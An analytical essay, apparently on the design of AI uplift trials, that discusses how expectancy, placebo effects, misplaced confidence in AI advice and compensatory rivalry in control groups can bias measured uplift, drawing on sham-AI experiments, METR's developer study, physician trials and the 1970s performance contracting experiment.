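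- The *boundary separation* is the distance between the lines. Someone who wants to be sure sets them further apart, and so answers more slowly but makes fewer mistakes.
- The *non-decision time* covers everything else, such as seeing the letter and pressing the key.

Kloft and colleagues had thought that people expecting help might move the boundaries closer together, giving quicker but less accurate answers. Instead, the fitted boundaries were about 2% further apart when the AI was supposedly on. The drift rate was about 6% higher and the non-decision time about 4% shorter. These estimates suggest that people took in information faster, were readier to respond and were slightly more careful. That fits the attention explanation better than the idea that people commit to answers sooner.

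How certain this difference in response time is depends on whether one counts people or responses. Kloft and colleagues put it at 0.12 standard deviations, measured on each person's difference between the two conditions. With 58 people, that gives a t statistic of about 0.9, well within the range of chance. Their statistical models estimated the difference much more precisely because they used about 22,500 individual responses. Those models allowed some people to be faster than others overall, but assumed that the sham AI affected everyone by the same amount. If the effect in fact varies from person to person, thousands of responses can show fairly precisely what happened to these 58 people but still leave a lot of doubt about anyone else, and the reported intervals are too narrow. Practice also had a larger effect than the sham AI, making people 23 ms faster in the second half of the experiment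 than in the first.

It is also unclear whether expectation caused the effect. After the team revealed the deception, only 27 of 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI. Another 27 said they had been somewhat suspicious, and 10 said they had not believed in it. The effect on response time was similar whatever people reported, and Kloft and colleagues take this as a sign that the model holds for everyone. But people who didn't believe in the AI had little reason to expect help from it, so something else may have caused the effect. People's answers about their belief are also not very reliable, since few like to admit that they were fooled.

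### Describing the AI as harmful

About half the participants read that the system was unreliable and risky, and that earlier users had performed worse and felt more stressed. The other half read that it had improved performance and reduced stress. Kloft and colleagues expected the negative description to produce a nocebo effect. Instead, both groups expected to do better with the AI on, and the team found no sign that the negative description had reversed the small gain in performance.

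This comparison is weaker than the one between "on" and "off" because the team did not assign the descriptions at random. It tested most of the negative group first and most of the positive group afterwards, so any change over those weeks in who volunteered or how the experimenters behaved could have affected the result.

In an online follow-up, all 90 participants received the negative description. They still expected to be faster and better with the AI, and many said this was because AI generally helps people. Those who had to prove they understood the description before continuing were less optimistic, and didn't expect to get more answers right with the AI than without it. So a clear enough warning can reduce expectations, though it didn't make them negative.

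Participants in the follow-up did not do the letter task. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a press release about the research, describes the follow-up as a replication with similar results, but it replicated only the finding about expectations. The claim that people perform better with an AI they have been warned about is based only on the 58 people in the laboratory. The finding about expectations may be more useful to someone running an uplift trial, because a line in the consent form saying that chatbots make mistakes probably won't leave the AI group with neutral expectations.

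### Newer experiments, including one with real chatbots

Von Felten and colleagues asked 28 students to click on targets with the same mouse under three descriptions: an ordinary mouse, one whose movements an AI predicted and smoothed, and one that an AI tuned using signals from a sensor on the student's other hand. Students rated their expected performance at about 5.6 out of 7 with either AI and 3.6 without. Their speed, accuracy, and ratings of workload and usability did not change. No one suspected the deception, and in interviews many still described the AI mouse as smoother or faster. One was glad not to have to move her hand so far.

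This looks like a failure to replicate Kloft and colleagues, but the study was too small to be conclusive. The team chose a sample of 28 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and the effect on letter recognition was much smaller. People are also so used to clicking with a mouse that believing they have AI may leave little room for their performance to improve.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an AI-access trial. In it, 162 people used one of six working GPT or Claude models to produce an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms. A landing page described the model accurately, as a better one, or as a worse one. In the notation used earlier, the tool stays at 1 and only the belief changes. The experiment could therefore detect gains that appear only when an optimistic user has a capable AI,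 which an experiment with a sham AI can't detect.

People's beliefs about which model they had changed how they worked. On the acronym task, those who thought their model was better than it was sent more and shorter messages, and submitted answers closer to the model's wording. Those who thought it was worse wrote longer messages and collaborated more. The quality of the results depended on the actual model, and Morabito and colleagues conclude that its description had no effect on quality.

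The results support a more cautious conclusion. Each step up in the real model's tier raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, went with a rise of 0.14 (confidence interval about −0.1 to 0.4), which is compatible with no effect or with one nearly as large as that of a better model. The scoring was also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. There was no group without AI, so the experiment compares high expectations with low ones but doesn't compare having AI with lacking it.

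### From short tasks to expert trials

None of these sham-AI or chatbot experiments recruited trained scientists, and each lasted a single session. It is debatable whether their small or absent effects carry over to expert trials.

One reason to expect little effect is that people can't make up for missing knowledge by being hopeful. A virologist who doesn't know that a step will fail can't prevent the failure by concentrating harder. Much of what an AI adds in such trials is information, which is part of the tool effect. Morabito and colleagues also point out that in long collaborations the model produces the output, so the user's attitude has less influence on it. Expectations also fade. In both of Kosch and colleagues' experiments, people rated their performance lower after the puzzles than they had predicted, and the AI group in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial lost some of its faith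 in AI over several weeks. Initial enthusiasm might last for a whole 20-minute task but only a small part of an eight-week trial.

However, short tasks leave almost no room for persistence. A word puzzle ends after 45 seconds and a letter trial after a second and a half. In laboratory work, a participant can often choose to try again. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt at a step has a one in three chance of success. Two attempts give a 56% chance of getting past the step, and three give a 70% chance. If later steps depend on that one, the advantage grows. The Tanzanian farmers had a whole season to act on their beliefs about their seed, and the gap between the open and blind trials was far larger than any effect in the sham-AI experiments, although that evidence has its own weaknesses.

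The point about knowledge is not decisive either. If Weger and Loughnan's result is real, their students knew more answers than they would otherwise have given. A trained scientist also knows much more than she can recall at any one time, and searching her memory more calmly or patiently could improve her score. The results from trained cyclists suggest that skill does not protect people from placebo effects, though cycling depends more on tolerating discomfort than planning an experiment does.

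The main reason to expect a large expectancy effect in expert trials is that participants who believe they have AI may persist longer, which none of the sham-AI experiments tested. Those experiments give better grounds for doubting that belief alone makes people much quicker or more accurate on a fixed task. The risk of bias is therefore greatest where participants choose how long they work or how many attempts they make, and smaller where everyone has the same short time and must answer every question.

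### When expectation makes uplift look smaller

Expectancy usually inflates the measured uplift, because most people in the AI group expect the AI to help, and any gain from that expectation is counted as an effect of the AI. The control group may add to the inflation if its members expect to do badly without AI and do worse as a result, which is a nocebo effect.

The bias reverses if people in the AI group expect the AI to hurt their performance. An expert who thinks chatbots are useless may resent having to consult one, or give up on it after one poor answer. If her pessimism also makes her less persistent in her own work, the AI group's score falls and the trial understates the tool effect. Kloft and colleagues failed to produce such an effect by describing the AI negatively, but they were trying to create doubts in people who mostly liked AI. They recruited nobody with a background in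 computer science and did not seek out sceptics. Doubts that a scientist has formed over years of checking citations are likely to be harder to shift than doubts created by a paragraph of instructions.

Other research suggests that nocebo effects on thinking are possible. Turi, Bjørkedal and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals*, gave 80 people sham brain stimulation before a task in which they learned from rewards. Their choices were less erratic when they expected the stimulation to help and more erratic when they expected it to hinder them. *The Role of Self-Transcendence and Cognitive Processes in the Response Expectancy Effect* cites a memory study in which negative expectations made people remember less, while positive expectations changed only how well they thought they remembered. If that asymmetry holds more widely, a few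 sceptics in an AI group could lower its average by more than the same number of enthusiasts would raise it. But the evidence is mixed here too, since the misleading tones that Schwarz and Büchel used neither impaired nor improved performance.

High expectations can also reduce effort, since someone who is sure the AI will do the job may not try as hard. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they had a superior model wrote shorter prompts and stayed closer to the model's wording, which looks more like leaving the work to the AI than like trying harder. Whether that raises or lowers the score depends on how good the AI is. With a model that frequently gives wrong advice, as those in the laboratory trial did, enthusiasts could do worse than sceptics.

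## Misplaced confidence and changed working methods

A participant has misplaced confidence when she overestimates how much the AI is improving her work. This may distort only her answers on an exit survey, or it may also change how she works. She might stop checking answers, choose a riskier plan, keep prompting the AI for something she could do faster by hand, take on more than the task requires, or think less hard. Unlike hope, which can improve a person's work whether or not it is justified, misplaced confidence always involves an error about the AI, and the changes it causes often make the work worse.

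### Feeling better and doing better

Psychologists call people well *calibrated* if their confidence matches their accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements gets about 70% of them right (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026).

AI can improve people's performance while making them worse at judging it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports that participants' scores rose by about 3 points and that they overestimated their scores by about 4. If they had attributed both the gain and the overestimate to AI, they would have reported a benefit of about 7 points. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, participants with a better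 technical understanding of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

Using AI can also make people more confident while making them less accurate. In the experiments reported in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly instructed to give right or wrong answers. Accuracy was about 46% without AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. When the AI was wrong, about 80% of the people who opened the chat followed its advice. Using the AI made people more confident even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

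Explanations from the AI may widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding the AI's explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Not every study finds this. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants in five groups predicted their scores on a final six-question test, and every group predicted too low. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions and those who had only the AI by 0.53, but the differences among the five groups could be due to chance. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that AI advice didn't change how closely people's confidence in themselves tracked their accuracy. Those people could still be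 overconfident, because someone can tell her stronger answers from her weaker ones and still rate them all too highly. The underestimates in the first study are harder to reconcile with the law-test result, although predicting a later score is a different judgement from rating work just done with AI.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The clearest example among experts is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The team then randomly allowed AI on 136 of the 246 completed tasks and forbade it on the other 110. Every developer therefore worked both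 with and without AI, and always knew whether AI was allowed. When it was, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |

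The measured slowdown is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 40%. It is also specific to the tools of the time, since METR's later estimates with newer tools differed. The trial is useful here because weeks of experience barely changed the developers' opinion of the AI. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6 for both kinds of task, so they knew roughly which jobs were long and which were short, but they misjudged the AI's effect.

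A slowdown is odd, because developers were told to use the AI as much or as little as they found helpful. Someone who wanted to finish quickly and noticed the tool slowing her down would stop using it, and her time would then be about the same as without it. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism kept developers from noticing, and they list over-optimism among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. One developer reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the job without it.

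This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The forecasts and later estimates show that developers held a mistaken belief, but not that the belief made anyone persist with the AI. Developers may also have used it because it made the work easier. One said that using AI "felt like less effort" and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference in effort or approach. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. People who knowingly choose a slower but more comfortable way of working aren't mistaken about whether the tool is worth having. The developers were still mistaken about time, which is what METR asked them to estimate.

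The developers seem to have checked the AI's work carefully. Three-quarters said they read every line of code it wrote, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. In the screen recordings that the team analysed, they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. These projects also have demanding reviewers, who would soon tell a developer about bad code. Confidence in the AI could still slow the developers down, because they had to read each suggestion they asked for before rejecting it.

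Developers may have spent some of the extra time on extra work. One said that without AI he would probably not have done as much to perfect a project's tooling, while another said the scope of his tasks didn't vary. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the task would take without it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more lines don't necessarily mean more functions. Developers who reported that their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against wider scope as the cause of the slowdown. In principle, though, a trial that measures only time will count any time spent on extra work as a slowdown caused by AI.

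### Overuse prompted by the experiment

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not blinded and that developers may have behaved differently because they were aware of it. Several developers said that taking part had sometimes led them to overuse AI in unproductive ways. They may have felt they should give AI a proper try because the study was about it.

To check whether this mattered, the team asked developers at the end whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. The paper describes the comparison inconsistently. The main discussion reports no clear effect and a summary reports similar slowdowns, but the chart's caption reports a greater slowdown among those who experimented or used AI as much as possible. With only 16 developers, grouped by their own recollections, the comparison couldn't have settled the question anyway.

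Unlike ordinary over-optimism, this overuse biases the trial's estimate. A developer who leans on AI because she thinks it saves her time will keep doing so after the study ends, so any time she loses is part of the effect of giving people like her access. If she leans on it because METR is recording her screen, she will stop when the study ends, and the time she lost is bias. The 19% slowdown may include both, and the trial cannot separate them.

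Knowing which tasks allowed AI could also have affected the tasks that didn't. Developers chose the order of their work after learning the assignments. If they saved the unaided tasks for times when they felt fresh, those tasks would have gone faster and AI would have looked worse. Nobody reported doing so, but the team couldn't rule it out.

### Taking more risks

Believing in a tool might also make people take more risks. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) put caps that record brain activity on 30 people, 27 of whom were included in the analysis. They told the participants that an AI would use the readings to sharpen their minds with inaudible sounds, but they played no sounds. Participants turned over cards one at a time, winning a few points for most cards and losing hundreds if they hit a bad one. They played with the device supposedly on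 and supposedly off, and the number of cards they turned over measured their willingness to take risks.

People expected to score 480 points with the device and 347 without it. On average, they took no clearly greater risk when they thought the device was on, although Aalto University's news page about the study reports that this belief made them take greater risks. Villa and colleagues call any average difference negligible, but their data don't quite support that. The coefficient they cite is half the gap between the two conditions. Doubling it gives 0.8 extra cards per round, with a 95% interval from 0.4 fewer to 2 more. People typically turned over 18 or 19 cards per round.

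They did find that the more a person expected to gain from the device, the more extra cards she turned over when she thought it was on. This is what one would expect if confidence encouraged risk-taking. But they had not randomly assigned people to expect a large or small gain, and people who expect a lot from a device may react to it differently from others.

After playing, participants still believed on average that the device had helped, and this belief had not clearly weakened. The team had fixed the outcome of every round in advance, so participants had little chance to discover their mistake. A scientist planning an experiment on paper is in much the same position. If she leaves out a pilot run because she trusts the AI to spot problems, she won't find out during the planning exercise that the pilot was necessary. She would find out in a laboratory trial, though perhaps not until weeks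 later.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Several recent trials have tested physicians with AI that was sometimes wrong. Most of these trials measured how much the physicians relied on the AI rather than how confident they felt, but the results show how trained people respond to bad advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's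 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Experience offers some protection against being misled by AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

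Figures like these come from planted errors, so they measure how experts respond to a mistake but not how often a real system would lead them into one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI for examining lung tissue. Pathologists went from right to wrong after using the AI in only 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% of observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

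Some experts who agree with a wrong AI would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Their 13 physicians held 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without, and the AI also ran unseen during the unassisted ones. When the AI was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while physicians who couldn't see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. Only the 17-point gap could be due to the AI's influence, and it wasn't statistically significant.

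The physicians in that study had some basis for rating the assistant as very useful, since their accuracy improved by 12.3 points, although consultations took 10.7% longer. The comparison probably overstated the assistant's benefit, because the physicians without it had no reference materials either. The company that makes the assistant is also among the affiliations listed on the study.

How much people check also depends on how hard checking is. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is hard to verify independently. METR's developers could run their code to see whether it worked. A biologist may need days in the lab to test one line of a protocol, and can't test it at all if she is only writing the protocol.

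### When an expert accepts a wrong answer

Suppose a biologist in the AI group asks the AI how long a step should last, gets a wrong answer and copies it into her plan without checking. Her score falls, but it isn't obvious whether to count the loss as part of the tool effect or the awareness effect.

The AI supplied the error. (She might have made the same mistake without it, as physicians often did in the unassisted consultations, but suppose she wouldn't have.) Whether the loss is a tool effect or an awareness effect depends on what she would have done with the same answer from the same AI on an ordinary working day. If she wouldn't have checked it then either, the loss is part of the tool effect. An AI that gives plausible wrong answers to people who don't usually check them is less useful, and its measured benefit should reflect that. But if she would normally have looked the figure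 up, and didn't because the trial had convinced her that the AI was exceptional, the loss is an awareness effect.

Suppose, as before, that participants average 50 without the tool and that the tool adds 10 points when they work as usual. The AI makes six wrong suggestions, each of which lowers the score by a point if it ends up in the plan. Ordinary checking catches five, and the 10-point gain already reflects the point lost to the sixth. Participants whom the trial has made overconfident check nothing, so all six get through.

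| | Works as usual | Overconfident because of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 50 |
| With AI | 60 | 55 |

The trial compares 55 with 50 and reports an uplift of 5. Five of the six errors count as an awareness effect and the sixth as part of the tool effect. The loss is an interaction because it requires both overconfidence and the AI's five extra errors. Without the AI, there are no suggestions to accept. Chassang and colleagues count an interaction as part of the treatment's effect, which would make 5 the right figure if users everywhere trusted the AI this much. A developer who wants to know how much the model can contribute to careful work needs the figure of 10 instead.

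Planting errors in an AI's advice can't separate these parts, because it changes the quality of the tool but not people's beliefs about it. The opposite experiment would keep the AI's answers the same and change what people believe. Morabito and colleagues came close to this with their oversold and undersold chatbots, but the effect on quality was too uncertain to tell whether keeping closer to a supposedly superior model's wording made people's work worse.

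### Which way the bias runs

Misplaced confidence inflates self-reported uplift by definition. In METR's trial, participants thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so a survey alone would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Misplaced confidence usually lowers measured uplift, because the errors participants fail to catch reduce their scores and the time they waste adds to their completion times. In the invented example, participants might say that the AI had added 15 points when it had added 5. It would have added 10 if they had checked its suggestions as usual.

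Less checking can raise the score, however, if the AI is more reliable than the person checking. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them the answer and citations of an AI called CORA and let them reconsider. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. This was much more common when the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer, although errors with convincing citations may also have been the harder ones to spot.

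Yet these physicians lost more correct answers through excessive doubt than through excessive trust. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to adopt its answer 61 times out of 171. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians who had copied it every time would have done about 5 points better than they did. Telling them to trust it completely would have raised the measured uplift, but it would also have led them to abandon correct answers more often.

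Misplaced confidence can also inflate measured uplift if the scoring misses the errors it causes. A participant who skips her checks finishes sooner, which will look like a benefit of AI in a trial that records time without holding quality constant. The same happens if graders reward a fluent, complete-looking plan and overlook a fatal error in it. METR's trial was fairly well protected against this because developers' work had to satisfy their projects' usual reviewers, and the time developers spent on corrections was included.

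Experts have more to lose than novices from checking AI answers carelessly, because they are more likely to catch errors when they check carefully. But they may also be less tempted to accept those answers too readily if they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that each one-point rise in people's confidence in their initial answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the AI.

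When a biology trial informs a decision about misuse risk, the main danger is underestimating uplift. Participants who trust a new model too much may copy its mistakes during a 16-hour exercise. Someone who used the model for months would learn where it tends to go wrong and check those parts, so it would be more useful to them than the trial suggested.

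## Compensatory rivalry in the group without AI

Uplift can also look too small because the control group does better than people without AI normally would, even when nothing goes wrong in the AI group. The methodologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell discussed this problem, called compensatory rivalry, in a 1979 textbook. Its successor, by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), describes it as a kind of social competition. When everyone knows who is in which group, the controls may try to show that they can do as well without the treatment.

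Compensatory rivalry is also called the John Henry effect, after a steel driver in American folklore. When John Henry learned that his output would be compared with that of a steam drill, he worked so hard that he beat the drill and died of overexertion. Gary Saretsky borrowed the name in 1972 for what he thought had happened to teachers in a large school experiment.

### The school experiment behind the name

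In the 1970–71 school year, the US Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal anti-poverty agency, paid six private companies to teach reading and mathematics to poor children who had fallen behind. This was called performance contracting because the companies' pay depended on results. One company guaranteed that its students in grades 7 to 9 would advance by 1.5 grade levels. It earned $82.50 per subject for each student who did, plus $15 for every further tenth of a grade, and nothing for students who fell short. The Albert Shanker Institute's *performance contracting* (1971), a column written during the experiment, likened such offers to a money-back guarantee.

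The experiment involved about 27,000 students in 18 school districts. The agency compared the companies' students with control students taught by other schools in the same districts. Both groups made similar progress. In eighth-grade reading, for example, the companies' students gained 0.9 grade levels and the control students gained 1.0. The difference in gains was never more than 0.2 grade levels in any grade for which the agency reported them. The agency concluded that the companies had not done significantly better than traditional schools.

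Saretsky suspected that the control teachers had done better than usual. If the companies succeeded, schools might replace teachers with contractors, so the teachers had good reason to prove they could do the job. According to Shadish and colleagues, he checked this by comparing the control classes' performance with that of the same classes in earlier years. In *The John Henry Effect* (1975), Saretsky later proposed that people in a control group may perform atypically if an innovation threatens their job, salary, status or usual way of working. He described four evaluations in which he believed this had happened.

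There is some independent evidence that school staff felt threatened. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, reviewed the experiment in 1973. Its *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment* reports that most school staff didn't know they would be involved until school opened, and that staff in several districts were openly hostile to the companies. But this hostility doesn't show that anyone taught better, and nobody monitored the control schools closely enough to know whether teachers worked harder or changed their methods.

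### Other explanations for the result

The control classes might have kept pace without rivalry. The agency gave the companies the weakest schools in each district, then looked for the closest control schools among the rest, which were often stronger. Of the 212 comparisons of starting scores by district, grade and subject that GAO counted, control students were ahead in 119 and the companies' students in 18. Students who start ahead tend to progress faster, so similar gains could hide a benefit from the companies' teaching.

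In one district, control classes in the first three grades also had more reading time, two hours a day compared with 45 minutes in the companies' classes. Longer lessons would be a sign of rivalry only if teachers had lengthened them because of the experiment. Control teachers were also free to teach to the test, whereas a contractor checked that the companies didn't. A teacher who did this to beat the companies would be competing, but her students' scores would exaggerate how much they had learned.

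Judged by their students' test gains, the companies also earned an average of only 33% of the maximum payment, which extra effort by teachers at other schools can't explain. GAO thought poor preparation had harmed the results, since most of the companies' teachers were new to the methods and some materials were missing when school opened. Garfinkel and Gramlich (1973), in *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance Contracting*, tried to correct for the poor matching and for errors in the starting scores. They concluded that the companies weren't capable of greatly improving disadvantaged students' education. GAO doubted that any statistical method could reliably correct the mismatch, but neither explanation for the disappointing result depends on the control teachers' effort.

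Saretsky avoids the mismatch between schools by comparing the control classes with earlier classes at the same schools. But coaching for the test or a new remedial programme would also make a class look better than earlier ones, and at least one control school had a special programme for students who were behind. Shadish and colleagues recommend interviews and direct observation for detecting rivalry. The agency had planned to interview some ninth-grade students in both groups about their schools and teachers, but dropped the interviews. The experiment shows that control teachers had a motive to compete, but it is weak evidence that they did so or that competing raised their students' scores.

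The John Henry legend is in some ways a closer match for an AI trial than the school experiment is. Saretsky's teachers could affect the result only through their students, but a biologist in a control group produces the graded work herself, so trying harder can directly reduce the measured uplift.

### Working harder and finding substitutes

Researchers use "compensatory rivalry" for two different responses. According to Saretsky, the teachers worked harder at their usual job. McCambridge and colleagues, writing about trials of behaviour change, say that Cook and Campbell used the term for people who try harder to change by getting help outside the trial. For example, a smoker who misses out on a new counselling programme might buy nicotine patches. McCambridge and colleagues attribute this reaction to disappointment with the assigned group, which is common because many participants join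 a trial hoping for a particular group.

In an AI trial, a control participant who works harder might read six more papers or check her plan twice. One who wants a substitute for the AI might phone a former colleague, find a specialist database or secretly open a chatbot. It may be impossible to tell from the scores which happened. In the running example, controls average 50 when they work as usual, and rivalry adds 4 points, for an average of 54. The average would also be 54 if two in five controls secretly used a chatbot that gave them the full 10 points.

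Researchers can look for forbidden chatbot use in computer logs and check whether the conclusions change when they exclude the people who did it, although excluding people after assignment can make the groups less comparable. Extra effort is harder to correct for, because researchers can't tell from a log which reading a participant did only because she wanted to win. Some substitutes for AI also belong in the comparison. A scientist without AI may well call a colleague for help on an ordinary working day, so the call biases the trial only if she wouldn't have made it without the experiment.

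Some control participants who find a substitute for the AI aren't competing with the group that has it. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* treats imitation as a separate problem from rivalry, in which a comparison group sees what the other group is getting and sets up something similar. A control participant who opens a chatbot out of habit still makes the uplift from AI look smaller.

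Sympathetic staff can have the same effect. In a study that Shadish and colleagues describe, homeless people with substance abuse problems received either their usual day care or an enhanced programme. Service providers complained that this was unfair and gave the usual-care clients some of the enhanced services. A laboratory supervisor might similarly give extra hints to people who can't use AI. Hong and colleagues made this less likely by concealing the assignments from study staff.

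### Rivalry and the Hawthorne effect

The *Hawthorne effect* is a change in people's behaviour because researchers are observing or studying them. It is named after experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne site. Early interpreters thought the attention workers received there had made them more productive, whatever the researchers changed. Jones (1992) re-examined the experiments and found little clear evidence of such an effect.

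Observation can affect everyone in a trial, whereas rivalry affects only the controls. Suppose that being observed adds 2 points to both groups in the running example. The AI group then averages 65 and the control group 52, and the difference is still 13. The effects of observation on the two groups may not cancel exactly if there is a limit to how much people can improve. McCambridge and colleagues suggest that the treatment can add less when taking part in a study has already led people to make some of the changes available to them.

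The Hawthorne effect seems to be small, at least in schools. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) pooled 38 studies that included both an untreated group and a group meant to capture the effect. Participants in the second group got special attention, did a matched activity or were told they were in an experiment. On average, the groups meant to capture the effect did 0.01 standard deviations better than the untreated ones (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.08), while the treatments in the same studies produced an average gain of 0.20. McCambridge and colleagues describe four later reviews, mostly of health and behaviour research. These usually found small effects of being assessed or observed, but not consistently, and often from weak studies.

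These results provide little evidence about rivalry. Extra attention or a substitute activity doesn't give participants another group to compete against, and it may even console them for missing the treatment. A trial could have no Hawthorne effect and still have a control group determined to outperform the treatment group.

### When experts might compete

Rivalry can affect a trial only if control participants know about the other group, see the comparison as a contest, care about the outcome, and can improve their results by trying harder.

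Participants in AI trials nearly always know about the other group, because they agree in advance to random assignment. Shadish and colleagues point out that people may compare themselves with others in any study, randomized or not, where they know what they might have received. A developer in METR's trial could have treated her tasks without AI as a chance to prove that she didn't need it, even though nobody was without AI for the whole trial.

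Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw argue that rivalry depends on the relationship between competitors. In their study of college basketball, teams' similarity and history of playing each other predicted how strong the rivalry was. Knowing that another group exists is therefore not enough to make its members rivals. Biologists in a trial may have similar training, but many will be strangers who have never competed against each other. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants worked alone and in separate spaces, so the two groups had little opportunity to compare their progress.

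A small trial may feel more like a contest than a large one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* describes an experiment in which people took a quiz and could win $5 by finishing among the fastest 20%. They worked faster when they thought they had 10 competitors than when they thought they had 100, although the chance of winning was the same. By this reasoning, six PhD-level biologists in a control group might be more competitive than 76 undergraduates. But the quiz rewarded people for beating others, which an hourly wage doesn't do. It also rewarded speed, and a biologist who hurries to keep up may make more mistakes.

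People may not try as hard against an opponent they consider superior. Scientific American's *Status Matters* reports that the psychologists Nathan Pettit and Robert Lount gave students simple team tasks, such as listing uses for a knife, and misled them about their opponents. When status was at stake, students tried harder against lower-ranked opponents than against higher-ranked ones. An expert who thinks chatbots are unreliable may work hard to avoid losing to someone who depends on one. If she thinks the newest models far surpass her, she may see no point in competing, or even give up. Rivalry could therefore become less common as models improve, although a contest between student teams is only loosely comparable to a trial of AI.

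On a task limited by knowledge, extra effort can help the control group only so much, which limits the bias from rivalry. A control participant who tries harder can search the literature, compare sources and recheck her calculations, but she can't look up practical knowledge that nobody has written down. If even the most thorough search would raise the control group's average only from 50 to 58, rivalry can't reduce the measured difference from 13 to less than 5. The possible bias is larger if the answers are easy to find but tedious to assemble.

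The length of the trial also matters. John Henry had to keep up his effort for a single contest. A biologist without AI might keep up extra effort through a 16-hour planning exercise, but she would find it harder over eight weeks in the laboratory. Fixed working hours also limit how much effort she can add, though she can still skip breaks or prepare the next session at home.

Pride is probably the main reason experts would care about the outcome, but wanting to look competent isn't always rivalry. Shadish and colleagues cite evidence from the psychologist Milton Rosenberg that people worry when experts are evaluating them, and so respond in ways they think will seem competent. A biologist whose protocol other biologists will grade has that worry whichever group she is in. Her effort becomes rivalry when she works harder because other participants have AI.

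A bonus for good work gives both groups a reason to try, so the controls may have little extra effort left to put into competing. A prize for the best result would be more likely to encourage rivalry.

Fear of replacement was central to Saretsky's explanation, but the teachers faced a more direct threat than most participants in an uplift trial do, because the school experiment tested companies that might take over the teachers' work. A biologist is unlikely to lose her job because of one trial's result, though she may dislike the idea that a beginner with a chatbot could do her work. Scientists who already use AI every day have less reason to prove that they can manage without it, and many would presumably prefer to have it back.

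### Evidence from unequal access to AI

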